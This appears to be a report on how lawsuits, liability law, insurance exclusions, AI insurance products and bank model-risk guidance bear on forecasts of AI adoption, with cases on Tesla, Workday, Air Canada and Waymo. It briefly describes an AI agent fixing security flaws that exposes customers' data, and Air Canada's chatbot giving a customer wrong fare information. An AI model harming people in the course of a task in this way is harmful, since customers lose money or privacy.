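A settlement that forces a company to redesign its product can matter more than a verdict, and a bill that a legislature is still debating deserves little more weight than a legal complaint. Verdicts are also rare, since fewer than one in a hundred US federal civil cases reach trial. The cases that do tend to be those where the two sides disagreed most about the likely result.

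### The Autopilot verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot is assistive AI because it steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

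In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensation. If the car had been autonomous, its maker would have had no driver to share that compensation with.

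The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged the court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to imposing punitive damages on Tesla when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

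The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so the limit would reduce its total from $243 million to about $170 million. For forecasting, whether the finding of fault survives matters more than which of the two sums Tesla pays, because either would show that a maker can owe well over $100 million for a crash that was mostly the driver's fault.

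Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. If the only possible outcomes at trial were losing $243 million or nothing, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla put its chance of losing below about 25%. Tesla may also have refused in order to discourage other claimants. Within weeks of the verdict, it settled two other Autopilot cases in California on confidential terms, so the verdict may have changed how it handles lawsuits.

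Any effect on use is harder to find. Tesla counted about 1.1 million customers with Full Self-Driving, its more advanced supervised system, at the end of 2025, up from 0.8 million a year earlier. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a standard feature on new cars in North America in January 2026, but a more direct explanation is that California was threatening to suspend Tesla's sales over its marketing of Autopilot.

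The $243 million award is roughly one day of Tesla's revenue, but a start-up that owed that much would probably close. Tesla's reaction is therefore a poor guide to how the makers of medical or legal software would respond to a similar verdict.

### Software suppliers as employers' agents

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, which sells personnel software to employers, and got none of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

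US discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a software supplier could be such an agent. She reasoned that employers who let software reject applicants have delegated one of their traditional tasks, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a program carries it out.

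Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A supplier sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically black college. The employers who buy it don't know this, so they can't be liable for intentional discrimination, and nobody would be liable if the supplier weren't.

The ruling took Mobley's allegations as true and did not find that Workday had discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes this as passing a "low bar". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that courts look more closely at the group after both sides have exchanged evidence.

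More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

In June 2026, Lin also widened Workday's possible liability, ruling that the company can be directly liable under California law for what it does at its headquarters there, even if the applicant lives in another state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

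The age claim could still fail without settling whether suppliers count as agents. Workday argues that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed and refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If Workday wins on this point, a forecaster should lower the expected cost of age lawsuits but leave the probability that suppliers count as agents mostly unchanged.

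Workday's filings contain rare evidence of how many employers use its AI. The plaintiffs said that many employers had rejected them or not replied. Workday says that 112 of these employers, or about 18%, had switched on one of the disputed AI features, and nearly 500 had not. These employers aren't a random sample, but the figure shows why the 11,500 organisations that use Workday's software shouldn't all be counted as users of its AI.

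To find out whether the 2024 ruling changed anything, a researcher would need to know when each employer switched the features on or off, and the case has not produced that data. A June 2026 ruling also let Workday keep its bias tests confidential, so outsiders will learn less about the software's accuracy.

Workday argues in its defence that recruiters decide whom to reject. If that defence succeeds, suppliers will have a reason to require a person's approval for every rejection. The software would then formally be assistive, although it might influence just as many decisions. Forecasters would therefore need to know how often recruiters overrule it.

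### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But according to another page on the site, the airline did not accept claims after travel. No one reviewed the chatbot's answer before it reached Moffatt, so this is the only one of the three cases that clearly involves autonomous AI.

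In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case about inaccurate information from the airline's website chatbot, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal applied ordinary negligence law and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another.

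National Magazine commented that courts probably won't settle the rules on AI and corporate liability in small claims cases. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a lawyer could have predicted it from existing rules, so it should have changed a forecast very little.

Air Canada may have removed its chatbot because of the decision. Ars Technica found no chatbot on the airline's website soon afterward, but the airline didn't confirm whether it had removed the chatbot. Air Canada had launched it as an experiment and could have ended the experiment for other reasons.

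Other companies probably had little financial reason to follow. If a chatbot saves C$5 per conversation, a company would lose money only if more than about one conversation in 160 led to an award of C$812, and most customers who get a wrong answer never sue. Awards for a missed cancer could be much larger, so even a few could exceed what the system saves.

### Statutes in Europe and Britain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive classifies software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Makers are liable for defects, including those introduced by updates, even without proof that they were careless. If technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

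The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient could therefore claim under it if software missed their eye disease, but someone who lost a lawsuit because of bad legal software, or was wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software, could not. The directive should matter much more to forecasts for medicine and transport than for law and finance.

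A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of those other claimants by making it easier to prove negligence involving AI. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims involving AI still depend on the separate laws of the EU's 27 member states.

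Similarly, a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee on 13 March 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A forecaster who treated either proposal as law would have been wrong, although the Florida bill may return.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. A company that the government has authorised answers to the regulator instead. The person must still take over when the car signals them to and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, so a law can take more than three years after it passes to come fully into force.

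Under a 2018 British law, a self-driving car's insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. When Parliament passed the 2024 Act, the government had still not listed any car as automated under the 2018 law. Clear liability rules did not bring self-driving cars onto British roads while permission and suitable vehicles were missing.

### Makers that volunteer to pay

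A maker can also end the uncertainty about liability by promising to pay for errors. Economists call this a costly signal, because the promise costs more for a maker with a worse product. Suppose an eye test earns its maker at most $45 and each harmful error leads to a $200,000 payout. If one test in 10,000 has such an error, the promise costs an average of $20 per test, which the maker might afford. If one in 1,000 does, it costs $200 per test and the maker loses money.

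A company's promise to pay for its AI's errors is less convincing when the company risks little by making it. A company with few assets can promise more than it could ever pay, and one with few customers would face few claims. A company can also limit the promise to situations in which errors are unlikely.

The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for its eye test, but hardly any patients with diabetes received such tests. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, its automated driving system, in Germany in 2022 and said it would take responsibility while the system was driving. In the US, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways at up to 40 miles per hour. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon, because of weak demand and high costs.

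Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, years before it had such a car to sell, and it still hasn't put one into wide use. Audi made a similar promise for a 2017 model and then gave up on the feature. A forecaster should therefore read such promises as evidence that a maker trusts its system under stated conditions, and look elsewhere for evidence of demand.

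A company that operates its own autonomous service takes on liability whether or not it is confident in the system, so operating one is a weaker signal than a voluntary promise to accept liability. Waymo, for example, runs its own cars and has no driver to blame for a crash, and Cruise was in the same position.

### Does liability speed up use or stop it?

One view is that clear liability rules speed up adoption because companies can price and insure the risk. The other is that heavy liability keeps useful products off the market. The history of earlier technologies offers some support for both views.

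In the mid-1980s, US vaccine makers faced more than 200 lawsuits a year over the whooping cough vaccine, and several left the market. In 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. The remaining makers could then predict most of their costs, and supply continued. Similarly, a 1957 law capped what nuclear plant operators would owe after an accident. Utilities then built dozens of reactors, though orders collapsed in the 1970s despite the cap.

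Small aircraft are the standard example of liability stopping production. US makers shipped nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, blaming lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna restarted production, and shipments reached about 2,800 by 2000. That was still less than a sixth of the 1978 level, so fuel prices, taxes and the supply of used planes probably mattered too.

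Medical implants provide better evidence because researchers could compare them with other devices. In the early 1990s, patients harmed by implants sued companies that supplied the plastics, including DuPont, and some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that implant patenting then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. Patents measure invention, not use, but AI suppliers could withdraw for the same reason. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model might earn a few cents from a medical case and face a lawsuit for millions, so its terms of use are worth watching.

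Liability can also encourage new technology. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell after US states limited doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. In a 1993 study of US manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that an increase in liability costs was associated with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. If AI follows the same pattern, the size of the expected liability cost relative to revenue per case matters more to a forecaster than whether a new rule raises or lowers that cost.

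The vaccine, nuclear and aircraft laws made liability both lower and more predictable, so they can't show which change mattered. The EU directive separates the two effects better because it makes the rules for software clearer but also stricter. If clarity matters more, companies should offer more autonomous medical software in the EU over the next few years than they would have otherwise. If the added cost matters more, they should delay EU launches or require a doctor's approval there for software that works without that approval elsewhere. A reasonable first test would be to compare the same products in the EU and Britain before and after December 2026, allowing for the EU's separate rules on AI.

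## Insurance cover and exclusions

A company that might have to pay for an AI system's errors can pass some of that cost to a willing insurer. In 2026 many US insurers obtained permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while a few sold affirmative cover, which explicitly insures against losses caused by AI. Business use of AI has kept rising so far, though some commentators expect the exclusions to slow it. Most published counts are of paperwork that may never affect a client.

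### How an insurer sets a price

An insurer estimates how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost, then adds its expenses and profit:

premium = (frequency × average loss) / (1 − share for expenses and profit)

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics that use the same AI software, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $200,000 claim (these numbers are invented). The expected loss is $2,000 per clinic per year. If expenses and profit make up 30% of the premium, the insurer charges each clinic about $2,857 a year.

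Both inputs normally come from past claims, but AI has produced few. An insurer that saw no claims from 300 clinics in a year still couldn't rule out a 1% yearly risk of a claim at each clinic, so the right premium could be between almost nothing and $2,857. Developers also replace their models often, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones.

The size of a typical loss is uncertain too. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI losses ranging from Air Canada's C$812 over a wrong answer about air fares to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement over copied books. That range overstates the uncertainty, because an insurer would never price those two risks together. Losses from a single task, such as reading retinal photographs, should vary much less.

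Insurers often don't know which clients use AI. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, quoted by CSIS, the organisers warned that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data on clients' use. This lack of data exposes insurers to adverse selection, because the firms with the riskiest systems may be the keenest to buy cover, and to moral hazard, because a firm may become careless once it has cover.

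One faulty model can also harm many clients at once. If the 10,000 clinics have independent errors, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year, costing $20 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that produces a claim at every clinic. The expected cost is still $20 million, but the standard deviation is about $200 million, and a year with the fault costs $2 billion. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting $2 billion at risk, that adds $16,000 to each clinic's premium. An insurer can avoid this added cost by capping its total payout, which helps explain why AI policies have low limits.

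The same thing can happen inside a single company. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

### The Berliner criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies them to generative AI. It was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives.

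| Group | Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Random losses | Without systematic checks on output, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | Faulty output could disrupt many organisations at once |
| Actuarial | Average loss | Fines and damage to reputation could make a typical loss large |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Data are scarce now, though there should be enough losses in the medium term |
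| Actuarial | Equal information | Insurers struggle to check how clients manage AI |
| Market | Adequate premiums | An extra charge for uncertainty could price out small firms |
| Market | Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Societal | Public policy | Governments may dislike cover for harmful or biased content |
| Societal | Legal permissibility | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing |

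In their research summary, Jia and colleagues identify three criteria as the most serious problems: maximum possible loss, average loss and unequal information. CSIS's account of this finding is unreliable. It lists the same three criteria in one passage but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another, and it counts five milder problems in one place and six in another.

Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective. They consider older kinds of AI, which classify or predict within a narrow task, relatively insurable. The AI eye test is one of these, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the conclusion about chatbots to it.

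### Exclusions in US policies

Most US businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to other people. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that insurers can adopt. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions that ISO has offered for these policies since January 2026.

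| Form | Cover it removes for harm arising out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products sold or work completed |

"Arising out of" is a broad phrase. A researcher at an insurance marketplace warns in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a later claim. Lyons expects court disputes over how broadly the wording applies.

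These forms matter less in medicine and transport because general liability policies normally exclude car accidents and often exclude professional services, so robotaxi companies buy motor insurance and doctors buy malpractice insurance. The forms matter more to equipment makers and to contractors who build infrastructure.

For law and finance, the more important exclusions are in errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through these policies too. Some insurers write their own exclusions. CSIS describes one proposed by W.R. Berkley that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could remove cover.

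Cyber insurers, by contrast, are generally clarifying how existing cover applies to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The hard cases involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. If a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws and the agent exposes customers' data, there may be no hacker and no unauthorised access to trigger the policy.

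### From a filing to a refused claim

In most US states, insurers file new policy wording with the state regulator before using it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. By 31 July, a review of state filings had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force, according to Rosanes.

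| Stage | Evidence in 2026 | What a forecaster can infer | When it could affect a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 4,078 state records | The insurer wants the option to exclude AI | After approval and the next renewal |
| Approval | Over 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries | The insurer may use the wording | At the next renewal, usually within a year |
| Use in policies | No national count | Some clients have lost cover | Immediately, if the client notices |
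| Refused claim | Lawyers expect disputes | The exclusion has cost a client money | Usually years after the policy began |

A record in force allows an insurer to add the exclusion to policies in that state, and the insurer could add it to all of them or none. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), cites the 2,369 records, but they can't support its headline because they are filings, not policies. An insurance group can also file the same wording in many states for several subsidiaries, so the number of records greatly exceeds the number of insurers.

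The share in force (58%) is lower than the approval rate (80%) partly because the two figures cover different sets of requests. Approved wording may also take effect later. Regulators approve most requests, so a forecaster learns little more from an approval than from the filing itself.

An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG filed one but has said it has no current plans to use it, according to CSIS. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler thinks that filings are a first step towards use, and for many insurers she may be right. The best evidence would be a count of renewed policies that carry the exclusion, which brokers could supply because they see many clients' policies.

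ISO published its forms in July 2025, six months before insurers could attach them to policies. Most business policies last a year, so the forms could take until the end of 2026 to reach all of them. Anyone who noticed the publication therefore had between six and seventeen months' warning. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. This is a more relevant signal for forecasting autonomous AI than the earlier forms, which apply whether or not a person reviews the output.

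An exclusion can deter a buyer only if the buyer knows about it. In a February 2025 survey of 600 firms by Jia and colleagues, more than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed their insurance already covered generative AI. Some were presumably relying on "silent" cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI. Such a firm could keep using AI after its insurer added an exclusion and learn of the gap only when it made a claim. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

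### Companies that sell AI cover

The sellers of affirmative cover usually examine a system before they insure it.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit per client | Check before cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed level | Depends on the contract | Munich Re's experts evaluate the model and base the price on its error rate |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and some regulatory violations | Up to $25 million | Armilla tests the model |
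| AIUC (Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million | An audit against AIUC's own standard |

Munich Re's policy can pay without a lawsuit, because the trigger is the model's measured performance. Armilla's is similar. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Armilla's policy might pay out if a chatbot that answered correctly 95% of the time in the company's tests later fell to 85%. This design may suit autonomous AI better than assistive AI, because an assistive system's results also depend on how well people catch its mistakes.

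Whether a limit of $25 million to $50 million is enough depends on the buyer. US doctors commonly carry malpractice cover of $1 million per claim, so a small clinic would rarely need more than these policies offer. A carmaker facing a verdict like the $243 million one against Tesla could recover at most about a fifth of it from such a policy.

Some AI insurance products exclude the companies most likely to want them. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance in 2024, but mainly for companies that develop or run their own models, so a law firm that uses ChatGPT might not be covered. The insurer CFC went further in June 2026, adding explicit AI cover to seven product lines, CSIS reports.

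The launch of an insurance product for AI is a weak signal of wide AI use. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, and AI use in medicine and law stayed low for years afterwards. Growth in total premiums would show that clients are buying cover, and higher coverage limits would show that insurers have become more confident. A renewal at a lower price would be more informative still, because the insurer would by then have seen a year of the client's losses.

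Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm only if their checks and conditions outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He works at AIUC, which benefits if people trust insurers' checks, but he sees less room for insurers to improve safety with small risks and defective products, where customers and courts already put pressure on makers. A forecaster should therefore look at what the insurer tested before treating a policy as evidence of safety.

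### Malpractice insurance for doctors and lawyers

A doctor who follows a bad AI suggestion has still made a medical decision, so an ordinary malpractice policy will usually cover the claim unless it excludes AI. When software decides alone, the patient may have to sue the clinic or the maker, and the doctor's policy may not apply. Existing insurance therefore favours assistive AI over autonomous AI, even if the autonomous system makes fewer errors.

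Malpractice insurers can also encourage a technology. In the late 1980s some US insurers cut premiums for anaesthetists who used new monitors that tracked patients' oxygen and breathing. The discounts followed new professional standards, so they probably reinforced a change that had already begun. A similar discount for clinics that use autonomous AI would be a strong signal, since the insurer would lose money if it misjudged the software.

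Lawyers' insurance policies often exclude fines and court sanctions. If a judge fines a lawyer for citing cases that AI invented, the lawyer may have to pay personally, though the policy might still cover a client's claim for the harm. This risk has little to do with the new exclusions, and it gives lawyers a reason to check AI output.

In England and Wales, law firms must buy insurance on minimum terms set by the Solicitors Regulation Authority. These terms list the exclusions an insurer may use, so an insurer can't add its own AI exclusion to the compulsory cover. Garfield AI, as an authorised firm, has to buy this cover too. A forecaster should watch for changes to the minimum terms, and for insurers that charge firms more for relying on AI or refuse to cover them.

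*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) proposes insurance as a substitute for human review. It gives the example of a passenger owed a $50 refund by an airline, who would never pay a lawyer $500 to recover it but might pay $10 for AI help. Ten minutes of review by a lawyer who charges $300 an hour would cost as much as the refund. Insurance could instead compensate the few clients who get bad advice, and premiums would rise with the error rate. But the premium would have to be a small part of the $10, and insurance alone wouldn't lift the rules against unauthorised practice.

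### Does a lack of insurance stop use?

CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that no insurer will cover is "effectively prohibited". Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, so the ships couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

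The example depends on the terminals' requirement, and some regulated work has similar rules. California requires robotaxi companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, and some US states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance. If no insurer would cover autonomous AI in such a field, the lack of insurance could be what stops any company without enough money of its own from using it.

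Most firms that buy AI software face no such rule and can accept the risk, as the largest AI developers already do. CSIS reports that OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million against claims that could run into billions, and that Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

AI use has continued to grow while exclusions have spread. The number of exclusion records rose from zero in mid-2025 to more than 4,000 a year later. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys. Contractors are among the businesses most exposed to the new exclusion forms. Rosanes reports that 38% of contractors in a 2026 ServiceTitan survey said AI had measurably affected their business, up from 17% in 2025.

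These figures are strong evidence against a sudden halt, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Use might have grown faster without the exclusions, and many exclusions may not have reached policies yet. Both surveys also count any use of AI, most of which is presumably low-risk. Comparing firms by renewal date would be a better test. If an insurer adds the exclusion to each policy as it renews, firms that renew in January lose cover six months before firms that renew in July. A researcher with access to a broker's records could check whether the January group cut back on AI first, especially AI that acts without review.

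More than 90% of the firms that Jia and colleagues surveyed wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But the survey included only firms that already used generative AI, so it left out any that a lack of insurance had kept from using it. Jia and colleagues find the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, used a small language model to make decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 simulated days. They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without. Final adoption averaged 84.38% with insurance and 74.97% without, a difference of about 28 firms. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without.

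The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions and provides no evidence about real firms. Part of the result comes from the design, because an uninsured loss strengthened a firm's memory of AI's risks, while a paid claim weakened it. The simulation also held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, although these are two of the main reasons insurers hesitate. Three quarters of the simulated firms adopted AI with no insurance, so a lack of cover did not prevent most of them from using it.

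### The history of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance developed much as AI insurance is developing now. The first policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits. ISO then wrote exclusions that removed digital losses from general liability policies, and specialist insurers sold separate cover. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017, including those at Target and Equifax, gave insurers more losses to study. CSIS estimates that the whole process took about 20 years. Claims Journal cites a Munich Re estimate that the global market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

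Businesses and hospitals adopted digital systems without waiting for cyber insurance to mature. Online sales grew from about 1% of US retail in 2000 to about 11% in 2019. The share of US hospitals with at least a basic electronic record system rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015, mostly after the federal government began paying them to adopt one. Hospitals took on a large new risk of data breaches in the process, so the federal payments seem to have mattered much more than insurance cover.

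Autonomous AI could differ from cyber risk because an error in prescribing or driving can kill, while a data breach rarely injures anyone. A hospital might refuse an uninsured risk to its patients even if it would accept one to its records. One fault in a popular AI model could also cause losses at thousands of organisations, and CSIS argues that this makes AI harder to insure than cyber risk. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed millions of computers, suggests that cyber risk has the same problem to a lesser degree.

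The history of cyber insurance is also a reason not to treat insurers as reliable judges of safety. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their clients' security. If AI insurers do the same, wider affirmative cover will show that firms can buy protection, but not that their systems have become safer.

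### Swiss Re's study of Waymo's claims

Motor insurance has provided some of the best evidence that an autonomous system is safe. In December 2024 researchers from Swiss Re and Waymo published a study comparing liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with the claims they estimated human drivers would have caused over the same distance in the same areas. They based the estimate on more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion miles of driving.

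| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo also did much better than people driving recent cars with modern safety features. It had only two injury claims, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, but even 72% would be large. Waymo helped write the study, so it wasn't fully independent. Still, injured people have a strong reason to make claims, which makes it harder for a company to hide serious harm.

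The study came after Waymo's first paid driverless rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and before its expansions of May 2025 and August 2026. An earlier version, covering 3.8 million miles, appeared in September 2023, a month after California let the company charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The insurance data therefore came too late to predict the launch, but they preceded most of the growth in rides. Waymo was already planning to expand, though, and might have grown just as fast without the study.

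Human drivers in the comparison caused about one injury claim per million miles, so even a self-driving car that caused no injuries would have to drive about three million miles before its record was unlikely to be luck. A company can't collect that evidence until it has a sizeable fleet on the road, so claims data is more useful for forecasting expansion than for forecasting a first launch.

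## Technical standards and supervisors' guidance in finance and infrastructure

Waymo's claims record became convincing only after its cars had driven millions of miles. Most buyers want to know beforehand how much evidence will be enough, and a technical standard can specify this. Without one, a metro's safety manager or a bank's risk officer has to choose a test, decide what counts as passing, and defend both choices if something goes wrong. With a standard, they can use a method that other experts have already agreed on, and suppliers can run the same tests for every customer.

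Standards often arrive too late to help a forecaster, though. Cities ran driverless metros for 28 years before an international safety standard for them appeared.

### From a draft to a contract

A headline about "a new AI standard" could refer to any of five stages.

| Stage | Who acts | What a forecaster can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A committee of experts, many from industry | Companies want a common rule, but its content may change |
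| Publication | A standards body | Suppliers can design and test to a fixed text |
| Recognition | A regulator | Meeting the standard counts as evidence of obeying the law |
| Certification | An independent assessor | One product or firm passed on one date |
| Contract requirement | A buyer | Suppliers that don't comply lose sales |

A regulator may recognise a standard long after it is published. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, came out in December 2011, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised it 19 months later. A buyer may also demand a certificate before any regulator has recognised it.

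Bank supervisors mostly work through guidance. They publish principles, and their examiners then ask each bank how it manages its models. Banks don't receive a certificate, and examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can read the guidance but can't see how strictly examiners apply it.

### Model risk guidance in US banks

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing models, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

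Suppose a bank wants software to estimate which credit card applicants will default. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the bank would first enter the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. It would then judge how much the model matters, based on the size of the loan portfolio and the purpose of the estimates, and scrutinize the model more closely the more it matters.

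Validation comes next, normally before first use. Experts independent enough to be objective examine the model's design and data, and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. A bank that needs the model urgently can use it before validation is complete, but should limit its use or monitor it more closely.

The bank monitors the model for as long as it uses it. If the model predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 customers and 500 occur, the bank needs to investigate. If the defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 35. Either the model has deteriorated or the economy has changed, and the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

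The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2011 version. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Under the 2011 guidance, validators were generally supposed to have no part in developing or using the model. The 2026 guidance gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation.

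A forecaster should treat this as a small reduction in the cost of using models, not as permission, since banks were already free to use them. Supervisors have tended to write guidance for models that banks already had. For example, the OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997, eight years after the company now called FICO introduced its general-purpose credit score.

### Models that nobody can fully explain

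A validator can read the formula in a simple credit score, but not in a model with millions of parameters. When studying a model's theory is impractical, the 2026 guidance allows other evidence, including comparisons with other models and measures of how much each input affects the result.

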